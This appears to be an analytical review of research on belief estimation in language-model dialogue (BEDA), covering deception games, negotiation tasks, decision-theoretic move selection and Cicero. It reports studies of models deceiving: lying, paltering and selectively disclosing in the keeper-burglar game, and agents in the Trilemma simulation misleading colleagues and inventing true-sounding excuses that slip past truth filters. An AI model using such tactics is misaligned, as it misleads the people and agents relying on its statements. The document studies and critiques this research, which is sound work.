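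The keeper, however, wants the burglar to be confident that the watch is in the can when it is in the tin. The operator K_B can't describe this. A burglar who has no idea where the watch is and a burglar who believes the keeper's story both fail to know that it is in the tin, so BEDA permits the same statements to each. The keeper should treat them differently, because the undecided burglar still needs persuading, while it may be best to say nothing more to the fooled one.

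*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders (2011)*, a study of the logic of lying, avoids the problem by using a belief operator instead of a knowledge operator, because lies produce false beliefs. This is a small formal change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that dropping the axiom that whatever someone knows is true gives an account of belief. The two acts in BEDA refer only to what the burglar knows, but BEDA could also use the probabilities it already has. The keeper could estimate how probable the burglar thinks it is that the watch is in the can, and try to raise that probability.

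The same property of knowledge makes one of the alignment conditions, P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε, redundant. If the burglar can know E only when E is true, then P_A(K_B E) can't be higher than P_A(E). A speaker who is 96 per cent sure that the burglar knows something must be at least 96 per cent sure that it is true. The condition would matter if the operator represented belief instead, because it would stop the agent from endorsing a counterpart's mistake for the sake of agreement. BEDA's estimators don't enforce the logical relation between knowledge and truth, so they can give a statement a 60 per cent chance of being true and a 95 per cent chance of being known.

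### Telling people what they already know

In their introduction, Li and colleagues describe the alignment act as drawing on common knowledge, but their definition only requires the speaker to be fairly sure that the listener knows the fact. The listener may not know that the speaker knows it too. Common knowledge requires much more. Everyone must know the fact, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The encyclopedia gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. The lateness becomes common knowledge when one of them announces it.

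Read strictly, the definition also limits the speaker to telling listeners what they already know, though this can still be useful. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's dress and says that it was his fault. Both of them already knew this, but now the guest knows that the waiter knows it. In a third, a cook tells a group of diners that at least one of them has barbecue sauce on their face. If two do, everyone can already see at least one messy face, but the announcement still has an effect. When neither messy diner reaches for a napkin at the first ring of the dinner bell, each realizes that the other must see a second messy face, and both wipe their faces at the next ring.

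An alignment act can work in the same way. If the keeper says, "I know someone told you I might lie," the burglar learns nothing new about the keeper's honesty but learns that the keeper has heard about the warning. If the neighbour says that water seems to matter most to the runner, the runner learns that the neighbour was listening and can object if the neighbour has misunderstood. This is useful because it changes what the runner believes about the neighbour's beliefs. BEDA doesn't estimate such beliefs for the alignment act, so it can't tell whether a confirmation is useful or wastes a turn.

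In two of the games, the requirement that the listener knows the fact hardly restricts what the agent can say. In Mutual Friends, the selected facts are about what the other player suspects, and people normally know what they suspect. In the camping game, Li and colleagues assume that campers know their own preferences, so the alignment act is available as soon as the agent has estimated the counterpart's ranking.

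### Selective disclosure and lying

Because the speaker must believe E, an adversarial act can't be a lie in the usual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. A true statement intended to deceive is a palter. Bronston's answer about his company's Swiss bank account may have been one. Some philosophers count palters as lies too, because the speaker implies something they believe to be false.

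Here is how the adversarial conditions apply to several things that the keeper might do when the watch is in the tin:

| What the keeper does | Description | Adversarial act? |
|---|---|---|
| Says the watch is in the can | Lie | No |
| Says the burglar's friend has opened the can, without knowing whether this is true | Bluff | No |
| Truthfully says, "I went to check on the can this morning," to suggest that the watch is there | Palter | Yes, if it is news to the burglar |
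| Says the watch is in the tin | Honest disclosure | Yes, if it is news to the burglar |
| Doesn't mention the tin | Omission | No, as there is no statement |

The definition therefore describes selective disclosure, or choosing which true and unfamiliar facts to tell someone. Selective disclosure can be used to deceive, but teachers, doctors and helpful strangers do it too. Nothing in the two inequalities makes the act hostile, and they are close to the conditions for informing someone in the old planning systems.

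A definition that separates palters from helpful information would have to consider the effect on the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL (2025)* measures this effect as belief misalignment, the distance between what the listener believes after a message and the truth. Suppose the burglar starts out thinking the two containers are equally likely to hold the watch, and the remark about checking on the can raises the can's probability to 80 per cent. The burglar is now further from the truth, although the keeper said nothing false. Revealing that the watch is in the tin would bring the burglar closer to the truth. BEDA treats both remarks alike because its conditions refer only to what the burglar knew beforehand.

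Selective disclosure is common among current language agents. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company whose employees let their agents divide up the work over Slack, a workplace chat program. Two of the agents find private messages showing that the employees they represent refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, who has harassed them. Both agents therefore want the task without Bob, and another agent presses them for a reason. Nobody tells them to deceive anyone.

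Of the 135 agents running on open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims. Another 66 misled the others without a specific false claim, by offering a true consideration as if it were their real reason. The remaining 28 didn't deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain. The false claims usually started from something true, such as real experience that didn't support the agent's conclusion. Only 8 of the 41 agents made a claim up entirely.

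In a variation on this test, an agent could create a true excuse. A colleague asked whether Alice was free at 4 p.m., and soon afterwards Bob proposed a meeting at the same time, the only slot he had. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent gave the earlier commitment as the reason Alice couldn't work with Bob and presented it as fixed, although agents usually asked the first colleague to reschedule when Alice didn't want to avoid Bob. The commitment was real and Bob didn't know about it, so mentioning it would satisfy both adversarial conditions, and a filter that checks for truth would not catch this kind of deception.

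*From Hallucination to Scheming (2026)*, a classification of deception by language models, treats fabrication, omission and technically true but misleading statements as separate mechanisms. BEDA's adversarial conditions rule out deliberate fabrication but permit true but misleading statements, and they don't apply to omissions.

### Nothing checks the message

All of this assumes that the agent says only what the constraint permits. BEDA filters the facts in the prompt but doesn't check the resulting message, and the printed examples include plain lies.

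In the main diagram of the extended abstract, the world set includes the facts that a figurine is in a tin and a comb is in a steel can. The keeper tells the burglar that the figurine is in the can, and later adds that the tin contains only a plastic comb. Both statements violate the requirement that the speaker believe what it says. In an example from the full paper, GPT-4.1 plays the keeper and says that a plastic box has been "untouched for a while", although the listed facts include that the burglar's friend opened it three hours ago.

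The language model can also ignore the selected facts, which leaves open the gap between belief and use that selecting them was meant to close. In one failure that Li and colleagues show, the keeper receives five facts that the burglar supposedly doesn't know. It uses none of them and repeats its earlier claim that a painting is in the enamelled container. The burglar opens the other container and finds the painting. One of the five facts was that the burglar had opened the right container four hours earlier and seen the painting, so the estimator was wrong to label it as unknown to him. Li and colleagues give the failure to use the supplied beliefs as one cause of such losses.

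Adding "tell the truth" to the prompt might not enforce the constraint. When Taraz and colleagues told agents never to lie on Alice's behalf, the share that made false claims stayed at about 30 per cent, and the number that did so without acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16 out of 100. A developer could instead have a second model list the claims in each draft and reject any that the constraint doesn't permit. In the burglar game, the keeper would then have to mislead using only true statements, which is harder than the task in the printed examples.

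### The case for a simple filter

Li and colleagues say they fixed the world set to study belief estimation and its link to dialogue acts without also having to decide which facts matter. They froze the language model because training it takes a lot of compute. They chose a small estimator because, in their experience, it estimates beliefs from a conversation about as accurately as a large language model with a fraction of the compute, though they would consider a larger one for tasks that need broad world knowledge.

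According to the extended abstract, BEDA's two acts capture "most strategic behaviors". The full paper proposes dividing them into finer acts, such as agreeing, conceding, hedging and committing. A concession is closer to an offer than to a statement of fact, so finer acts could bring BEDA nearer to what negotiators do. The full paper also proposes a world set that grows and shrinks during the conversation, which could include facts that the designers hadn't thought of.

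Neither change would add a payoff, allow for false beliefs or check the finished message. But a developer may not need the theory to be right. Filtering out facts the counterpart already knows gives the language model a shorter and more relevant prompt. That might improve its messages even if the model lies, ignores half the list or defaults to a familiar strategy. On this reading, BEDA is a method for selecting what goes into a prompt, and its inequalities explain that selection better than they explain what the agent says.

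## What the BEDA experiments show

Li and colleagues tested BEDA on three games. In the first, a keeper and a burglar compete. In the second, Mutual Friends, the players cooperate, and in the third, two campers both compete and cooperate. Only the keeper uses BEDA in the first game, while both players use it in the other two.

### From one question to a conversation

The burglar game began as a written test. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) asked models to imagine being in a house with a burglar who wants to know which of two rooms holds an extremely expensive item. In the prompt, only the model knows what is in the rooms, and it wants to prevent the theft. The model then recommends a room. In another version, it sticks a misleading or an honest label on one of two boxes. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98.3 per cent of the room questions and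 all of the box questions. The much older GPT-2 XL chose it about half the time.

In a harder variant, the burglar has learned that the model plans to name the wrong room. The model can then deceive the burglar by naming the right room, which sends the burglar to the other one. The model needs a second-order belief to work this out.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that these prompts supply both the burglar's information and a goal that only deception can achieve. The model therefore doesn't have to infer a hidden mental state. The score also depends only on what the model recommends, not on whether a burglar believes it.

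In the Conditional Keeper-Burglar Game, the keeper has to fool a burglar who replies. Each player starts with randomly assigned background facts of five kinds. Someone may have told the burglar that the keeper lies. A container may have been opened some hours ago by the burglar, the keeper or a friend, or a noise may have come from one. The keeper has to work out from the conversation which of these facts the burglar knows. The test set has 150 settings, with an average of three facts each.

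A keeper's success depends partly on the burglar. A burglar who picks at random opens the wrong container half the time, whatever the keeper says. A credulous burglar makes any keeper look skilful, while one who has already seen where the watch is should be very hard to fool.

BEDA keeps Hagendorff's tip-off, that the keeper may lie, as one of the five facts. If the burglar already knows this, BEDA's selection rule drops the fact from the keeper's list. This may work against the keeper, who would need the fact to try a double bluff.

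### The burglar game

The table shows how often the burglar opened the wrong container, averaged over three runs. Besides BEDA, Li and colleagues tested a keeper with no belief estimates, one that reasoned step by step, one that reflected on its own answers, and one that received randomly chosen beliefs.

| Model | No beliefs | Step by step | Self-reflection | Random beliefs | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
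| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 77.7% | 69.3% | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 58.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.6% | 34.9% | 44.3% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 35.7% | 44.5% | 41.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 63.1% | 54.6% | 52.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2% | 63.9% | 64.0% | 80.9% | 92.7% |

BEDA did best with every model. Compared with using no beliefs, it added between 5.0 points (Llama 2 13B) and 20.6 points (GPT-4.1-nano), with an average of 11.4. These figures come from the paper's table, although its text attributes the smallest and largest gains to two other models. BEDA's lead over the best alternative was sometimes much smaller, at 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. With Llama 3.1 8B, even the keeper using BEDA would have done better if the burglar had ignored it and chosen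 by coin toss.

The random beliefs are the most informative comparison. Unlike a plain keeper, a BEDA keeper gets background facts it can build a story from and a reminder that the burglar has beliefs. A keeper with random beliefs gets the same kind of help, but the facts it receives as unknown to the burglar are chosen at random. Random beliefs added only 1.9 points on average, so the extra material explains little of BEDA's gain. The other 9.5 points came from better estimates. A random list may be longer or shorter than the estimator's, which could distort the comparison. Swapping beliefs between conversations, as Xie and colleagues did between matches in hide-and-seek, would have avoided this problem.

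With only 150 settings, some of the gains could be luck. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on *n* games, is

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For Llama 2 13B, with rates of 0.466 and 0.516 and 150 games each, the formula gives a standard error of 0.058, or 5.8 points. The 95 per cent interval for the 5.0-point gain runs from about −6 to +16. The three runs don't narrow it much, because they reuse the same settings at temperature 0. Even 450 independent games each would give an interval of about 6.5 points on either side of the gain, which still includes zero. The formula may overstate the error somewhat, since both keepers faced the same settings and a paired comparison would be more precise.

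By the same calculation, the gains for GPT-4.1-nano and the two Qwen models are too large to attribute to chance, the gain for GPT-3.5 is borderline, and the gains for the three Llama models could each be due to chance. If the errors for the seven models are independent, the average gain of 11.4 points has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Mutual Friends

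He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, created Mutual Friends to study cooperation between people with different private information. Each player has a list of 5 to 12 friends with three or four attributes each. Pairs of online workers had five minutes per game and produced about 11,000 dialogues. Players' questions gave away information about their own lists, since someone who asks whether the other player knows anyone from Columbia probably has friends from there. People tended to begin with attributes that had few different values, such as whether a friend prefers mornings, because asking about these can rule out many friends at once.

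In the BEDA version, two copies of a language model talk for at most 20 turns. Li and colleagues report testing on all 1,117 games in the original test set.

| Model | No beliefs | Step by step | Self-reflection | Random beliefs | MindDial | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 77.9% | 76.5% | 75.1% | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 62.2% | 55.7% | 33.3% | – | 70.4% |
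| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3% | 29.8% | 19.1% | 15.9% | – | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.7% | 62.3% | 37.7% | 41.1% | – | 64.1% |

BEDA's average gain over using no beliefs is 9.3 points, but it falls to 4.0 without GPT-3.5. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with BEDA, although the paper's text lists it among the models on which BEDA did best. In the extended abstract, Li and colleagues leave out this model and the random-belief results for Mutual Friends.

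The 30.4-point gain for GPT-3.5 probably doesn't come from a fair comparison, because Li and colleagues seem to have copied the results for no beliefs and for MindDial from Qiu and colleagues instead of running the games again. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the success rates and average numbers of turns in these two conditions match those that Qiu and colleagues had published earlier. These four rows are also the only ones without token counts.

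If so, the two experiments differed in more than their use of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-3.5 and kept only games that human players had solved. They also told the players to "mention as few attributes and friends as possible", whereas BEDA's prompt includes the instruction "When describing a friend, give all his attribute values." A player who follows BEDA's instruction gives the other player much more to compare with their own list, regardless of what either player believes.

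The other three models had no earlier results to copy. Their average gain is 2.9 points, nearly all of it from Qwen2.5 14B, which gained 8.4. The changes for GPT-4o-mini (+1.6) and Qwen2.5 7B (−1.4) are well within the sampling error of about 4 points either way for 1,117 games.

With GPT-4, MindDial scored 76.0 per cent and random beliefs scored 75.1. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that estimating beliefs isn't enough without a better way to use them. But with GPT-3.5, MindDial led by ten points, 24.3 per cent to 14.3. If the MindDial figures come from the earlier experiment, neither comparison is reliable.

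Random beliefs also have a different effect here than in the burglar game. They cut the success rate by 35.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, 17.4 for Qwen2.5 7B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5 14B. The prompt contains the other player's supposed beliefs about the friend and an instruction to check the agent's list for someone who fits, so a random description sends the agent looking for the wrong person. BEDA's average lead of 22 points over random beliefs therefore mostly reflects the harm that false beliefs do.

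Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't score lower with random beliefs. GPT-4 may have ignored descriptions that didn't fit the conversation. That explanation is less likely for GPT-3.5, whose score rose by 3.6 points. A simpler explanation is that its copied score without beliefs is too low, and that it would have done better under BEDA's instructions even without beliefs.

### What the campers' reward measures

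For the camping game, Li and colleagues publish two bar charts without the underlying numbers. One shows the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The other shows the "agreement reward", which they define as the average utility in negotiations that reach agreement.

The reward in the chart is almost certainly the combined score of both campers. It can't be one camper's score, because the scale runs from 32 to 37 and one camper can't score more than 36 even by taking everything. Li and colleagues say they follow the same method as Qiu and colleagues, who reported combined scores of 34.0 to 36.0 for the GPT models, which fit this range.

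BEDA had the highest reward with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and made better deals than the alternatives with Llama 2 7B. The Llama result is more impressive because MindDial had to train that model further, while BEDA used it unchanged. With the two GPT models, Li and colleagues call BEDA's agreement rate "competitive" but don't claim it was the highest. They ran the GPT-4 games only once.

The gains can't have been large, because the scale ends at 37, only a point above the average for campers who divide all the packages without considering anyone's preferences. The abstract calls BEDA's result "the optimal deal relative to all baselines", but this means only that its average was the highest among the methods compared. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, the BEDA paper doesn't report how many deals were Pareto optimal.

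Because the reward leaves out failed negotiations, a method can also raise it by failing more often where a deal would score low, such as when the campers have identical rankings and nothing to gain by trading. Readers therefore need to consider the agreement rate alongside the reward.

A joint score also can't show whether BEDA helps one negotiator against another, although Li and colleagues justify the adversarial act partly as a way for a negotiator to protect its own interests. To test whether BEDA gives a negotiator an advantage, they would need to pair a camper that uses it with one that doesn't and report the two scores separately.

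### Other explanations for the gains

BEDA changes several things at once, and the constraint on what the agent may say is only one of them.

The instructions matter most in Mutual Friends. Li and colleagues print BEDA's prompts but not those of the other methods, so BEDA's prompts can be compared only with the one behind the copied results. A printed example with GPT-4 suggests that the other prompts also differed from BEDA's. With BEDA, a player called Bob opens by describing a friend's degree subject, employer and preference for the outdoors. Without beliefs, he only asks whether the mutual friend prefers working outdoors, and with step-by-step reasoning he asks the same question word for word. BEDA's instruction to give every attribute could explain this difference even if the beliefs had no effect.

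BEDA pairs needed 7.7 turns on average, compared with 8.6 for pairs without beliefs. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the constraints, but describing friends in full could also account for some of it, because players who do so will usually need fewer messages.

The burglar prompt contains no such advice, but the paper is inconsistent about what the keeper receives. One passage in the appendix describes a list of facts the burglar is assumed to know, while another describes a list of facts the burglar lacks. The printed prompt has separate slots for "your opponent's belief state" and "your belief state". If the keeper saw both, BEDA was doing much the same as MindDial in this game, but with a better estimator. The gain over random beliefs would still show that good estimates help, but it wouldn't show that restricting the keeper to certain facts helps.

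BEDA also has an advantage because its estimator was trained on the games, while most of the other methods had no such training. The estimator learned from 400 examples of the burglar game, 500 camping dialogues and 1,000 games of Mutual Friends, which yielded 67,690 labelled examples. Better estimates would probably help MindDial too, since Qiu and colleagues found that its success rate rose when a more accurate model supplied the beliefs.

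None of the comparisons separates the effect of the estimates' quality from the effect of how the agent uses them. To do that, Li and colleagues could have given two agents the same trained estimator and the same instructions. One agent would see every estimate, labelled as known or unknown to the counterpart, and the other would see only the facts that pass the constraint. Any difference between their results would be due to the constraint.

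The results are also uncertain because the reported figures exclude answers in the wrong format, which models sometimes gave even after Li and colleagues had adjusted the prompts by hand. The paper doesn't give the number of exclusions for each method. Suppose one keeper produces 140 valid games out of 150 and wins 70 of them, while another produces 110 and wins 66. The second has the higher reported success rate (60 per cent against 50), but the first has won more of the 150 games. Exclusions on that scale could reverse some of the smaller differences in the tables.

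### When the selected beliefs go unused

In the failed burglar game mentioned earlier, the keeper, James, wants Peter to open an enamelled container instead of the plastic pouch that holds a painting. BEDA gives James five facts that Peter supposedly doesn't know, and he uses none of them:

| Fact on James's list | What James could do with it |
|---|---|
| The painting is in the pouch. | Nothing, as it gives away the answer |
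| The enamelled container holds a paperclip. | Nothing, for the same reason |
| James is probably lying to Peter. | Nothing, as it would make Peter trust him less |
| Peter opened the pouch four hours ago and saw the painting. | Little, as Peter already knows this |
| Peter's friend Larry opened the enamelled container five hours ago. | Hint that Larry put the painting there |

The unused facts would hardly have helped James, though Li and colleagues blame the loss partly on his failure to use them. Three of them would have damaged his case, and the hint about Larry wouldn't have worked because Peter saw the painting in the pouch an hour after Larry's visit. James needed to know that Peter had seen the painting, so that he could invent a reason why it had moved in the last four hours, but the estimator got this belief wrong. The failure is therefore as much evidence of a mistaken estimate,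 and of a rule that ignores payoffs, as it is of unused beliefs.

A failed game of Mutual Friends is a better example of an unused belief. GPT-3.5, playing Bob, is talking to Alex, who thinks the mutual friend went to the University of Redlands and prefers mornings and the outdoors. Alex doesn't know the friend's hobby. Only one of Bob's five friends went to Redlands, and that friend also prefers mornings and the outdoors, and likes foraging. Alex's belief therefore points to only one person on Bob's list. Instead of naming this person, Bob announces that they have found a friend whose hobby is "animal fancy", which no one on his list has, and calls it close enough to 3D printing.

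Even a successful game doesn't always follow the theory. In a printed example with GPT-4.1, the keeper wants to protect a Rolex in a resin container. The estimator at first detects two of the four facts that the burglar knows, then detects the other two after the burglar mentions them. One of these later facts is that a friend, David, opened the other container, a Tupperware box, three hours ago. The keeper wins partly by repeating this fact and reinterpreting it to argue that the watch could still be in the Tupperware. But the burglar has just mentioned this fact, so it fails the condition for an adversarial act.

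### The models are old

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The newest in the tables, GPT-4.1-nano, came out in 2025 and was the smallest in its family. Li and colleagues ran the open models in a compressed form, which may have weakened them further. Their paper has had only one version since December 2025, and there appears to be no published replication on current models.

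Some of the older models were too weak for the method to help. In trials with 50 games of Mutual Friends, none of the three Llama models succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time under any of the five methods tested, including BEDA. The models invented friends, misunderstood the task or repeated themselves. Li and colleagues argue that constraints reduce such repetition, but one of their examples shows two BEDA players stuck in a loop. The researchers left the Llama models out of the main experiment. If all three had been included and gained nothing, the average improvement would have been 5.8 points instead of 9.3.

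A current model might gain less from BEDA because it could infer more of the burglar's knowledge itself. But GPT-5.4 struggled to infer its opponent's expectations in hide-and-seek and chose well once it had them, so a trained estimator could still be useful. A stronger model playing the burglar should also be less likely to doubt what it has seen in a container, so a keeper that can fool GPT-3.5 may have much more trouble fooling it.

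## Choosing a move by predicting the reply

BEDA's selection rule has no payoff term, so a keeper that follows it can make the one statement that gives the watch away. Decision theory adds that term with a method that works for any conversation. The agent estimates how the counterpart would reply to each possible move and what each reply would be worth, then makes the move with the highest average payoff.

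### The expected-payoff rule

In symbols, the agent chooses

a\* = argmax_a Σ_b P(b | h) · Σ_r P(r | a, b) · U(a, r)

- *a* is a candidate move, such as an offer, and *a\** is the one the agent makes. "Argmax" means the candidate for which the rest of the formula is largest.
- *h* is the conversation so far.
- *b* is one possibility for what the counterpart wants or believes, such as a particular ranking. P(b | h) is its probability given the conversation, which is the belief estimate.
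- *r* is a possible reply. P(r | a, b) is the probability of that reply if the agent makes move *a* and possibility *b* is true.
- U(a, r) is the agent's utility when it makes move *a* and gets reply *r*.

The inner sum is the average payoff of a move against one kind of counterpart. The outer sum averages this payoff over all the kinds the agent considers possible.

Suppose the agent is a camper who ranks food first, then water, then firewood, so that the packages are worth 5, 4 and 3 points respectively. The counterpart is either a firewood-lover, who ranks firewood first, then water, then food, or a food-lover, who has the same ranking as the agent. Both kinds accept any deal worth at least 18 points to them. If the counterpart rejects the offer, the talks end and the agent gets 5 points.

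| Offer | Agent's points | Worth to a firewood-lover | Worth to a food-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: agent keeps 3 food, 1 water | 19 | 23 (accepts) | 17 (rejects) |
| Y: agent keeps 2 food, 1 water, 1 firewood | 17 | 21 (accepts) | 19 (accepts) |

Write *p* for the probability that the counterpart is a firewood-lover. The average payoffs are

X: 19p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 14p
Y: 17

X is better only if 5 + 14*p* is more than 17, so *p* must be above 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

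Now suppose that *p* is 60 per cent. An agent that receives only the likeliest type, as BEDA's campers do, will treat the counterpart as a firewood-lover and offer X, expecting 19 points. On average it will get 13.4 points, 3.6 fewer than it would get from Y. The estimate correctly identified the likelier type, but the agent also needed the probability to work out that Y was the better offer.

The agent can also use the rule to value asking a question first. If the counterpart answers honestly, the agent can offer X to a firewood-lover and Y to a food-lover. It then averages 17 + 2*p* points, or 18.2 when *p* is 60 per cent. That is 1.2 points more than offering Y straight away, minus any loss from using up a turn or revealing some uncertainty.

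The 86 per cent threshold depends on the assumption that a rejection ends the talks. If the agent can carry on and expects *v* points from doing so, X is better when *p* is above (17 − v)/(19 − v). For *v* = 15 the threshold falls to 50 per cent, so an agent that treats every offer as its last will be too cautious. But to know *v*, the agent has to predict the rest of the negotiation.

### Scoring every split

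Neither X nor Y is the best offer. A program can check all 64 ways to divide the nine packages. If the agent keeps three food and one firewood, it gets 18 points, and both kinds of counterpart accept. If it keeps three food and two water, it gets 23, but only the firewood-lover accepts. The second offer is better when *p* is above 13/18, or about 72 per cent. A language model that generates only two or three offers could easily leave out both.

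The Bayesian agent from Cui and Lin does list every split, and gives each one this score:

score = own points + λ · (counterpart's expected points)

The expectation is an average over the six possible rankings, weighted by the agent's belief estimate. In the main tests λ was 1, so the score was the expected joint total. This score depends on the whole distribution but doesn't account for whether the counterpart will accept. In the example above, X scores 36 + 6p and Y scores 36 + 2p, so the agent would prefer X even if it were 99 per cent sure that the counterpart was a food-lover, who would reject X.

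The calculation at least ties the offer to the belief. Cui and Lin tested whether a prompted 70-billion-parameter model's offers followed its beliefs without a calculation. In the 679 turns where the model made a clear offer, it chose the split with the highest joint total under the ranking it rated most likely only 31.1 per cent of the time. A selfish negotiator has good reasons to depart from that split, so this doesn't prove that the model ignored its beliefs in the other turns. In car negotiations studied by Cosentino and colleagues, the final deals followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed the two sides' preferences, which is another sign that models don't calculate.

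### Choosing words by their effect on a listener

An offer is only part of a message. The Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, applies similar reasoning to the choice of words. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every utterance at face value and rules out whatever is inconsistent with it. The speaker then prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the truth. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) sets it out, the probability that a speaker who knows state *s* chooses utterance *u* is

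P(u | s) ∝ exp(α · U(u; s)), where U(u; s) = log P_lit(s | u)

P_lit(s | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state *s* after hearing *u*. *From partners to populations* (2021) also subtracts a penalty for longer utterances. α controls how strongly the speaker favours the best utterance. When α is zero, the speaker picks at random among true utterances, and as α grows, the speaker almost always picks the best one.

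Suppose the runner wants water most, and the listener initially thinks the three items are equally likely to be the runner's favourite. The runner could say "We want water most" or "Food isn't our top item". The first raises the listener's probability for the truth to 1, which has a logarithm of 0. The second raises it to one half, which has a logarithm of −0.69. The runner chooses the first sentence two thirds of the time when α is 1, and 94 per cent of the time when α is 4. A more sophisticated listener can apply Bayes' rule to these probabilities to work out what a speaker probably meant by a vague remark.

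This speaker wants only to inform, but researchers have put other goals into the same formula. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a polite speaker, asked about a haircut, whose utility is a weighted mix of informing the listener and making them feel good. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), one speaker recommends the best action for the listener ("Cross after that car passes!"), while another speaker gives whatever information will help the listener choose well. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the goal of helping the listener choose to model answers to "why" questions. A good answer raises the reward the listener can expect from acting on it.

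All these speakers try to help the listener. The natural way to model a negotiator is to replace the listener's reward with the speaker's own. When α is very large, the model then becomes the expected-payoff rule with sentences as the moves. The neighbour who ranked water last could have told the runner so, which would have been more informative than talking about bigger fires. But a speaker who cares about points would compare the deals each remark was likely to lead to, and might well prefer to talk about the fires.

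Once speakers choose this way, listeners can no longer assume speakers are trying to help. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) cites the view that assuming speakers are cooperative is the framework's most limiting idealisation, and adds a variable for whether the speaker is honest. A runner using such a model would have to estimate the neighbour's honesty and food ranking together from the same few messages.

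### Haggling on Craigslist

Several systems choose the move first and leave the wording to a separate component. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early neural system of this kind, built to haggle over second-hand goods. The team collected 6,682 conversations in which pairs of online workers bargained over real listings from Craigslist, a classified advertising site.

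The system has three parts. A parser uses simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a dialogue act, so "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150). A manager picks the next act from fewer than ten types and fills in a price. A generator then finds a sentence that a person used in a similar situation and inserts the new price.

One manager was trained to imitate people, and another was trained by reinforcement learning to get the best price. Another system was trained for the same goal but chose words directly, without first choosing an act. Utility was 1 at an agent's target price, 0 at the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target, and −1 in training if the talks failed. People then bargained with each system and rated how reasonable and human its behavior seemed.

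| Who people bargained with | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Deals reached | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Imitates human acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Imitates human acts, prices set by hand-written rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Trained for price, chooses acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Trained for price, chooses words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |

Separating the act from the wording kept the language sensible. The word-level system did not separate them, and after it was trained for price, three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of its output. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up".

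The separation didn't improve the strategy. The utility of 1.00 must cover only completed deals, since so many talks failed. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the act-level agent trained for price averaged −0.56, while the one with hand-written rules averaged −0.08. The agent trained for price had learned to name a price and refuse to budge. This worked in training because its practice partner, a model of human bargainers, usually gave in after a few rounds, but real people got annoyed and left. He and colleagues had given the agent a clear goal and a fixed list of moves, but the P(r | a, b) it had learned was wrong for real people.

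The rules did better because they included small compromises. In a second game, where two players divide books, hats and balls, the rule-based agent also kept an estimate of how much its partner valued each item. When the two sides disagreed, it gave up the item with the lowest value to itself relative to its value to the partner. The agent and its human partners each averaged 5.2 points.

### Cicero

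The best-known system of this kind is Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league of Diplomacy in 2022. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, players talk in private pairs and make promises they don't have to keep, and then they all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero chose its moves and messages.

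Cicero first predicted what every other player would do. It combined an imitation model, trained on human games, with an estimate of how much each move would benefit the player making it:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would play move *a* after that conversation, Q(a) is the move's expected value to that player, and π(a) is the resulting prediction. The smaller λ is, the further the prediction moves from human habits towards the player's best move. The exponential works as it does in the Rational Speech Act model, with 1/λ in place of α. Since each player's best move depends on the other players' moves, Cicero repeated the calculation many times and averaged the results.

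Suppose, using invented figures, that England promises to retreat, and people who make such promises keep them 80 per cent of the time. Attacking would be worth one point more to England than retreating. With λ at 5, the predicted chance of an attack is 23 per cent, and with λ at 0.5 it rises to 65 per cent. Cicero rated a promise as less likely to be kept when the other player would gain by breaking it. It had no separate component for detecting lies in incoming messages.

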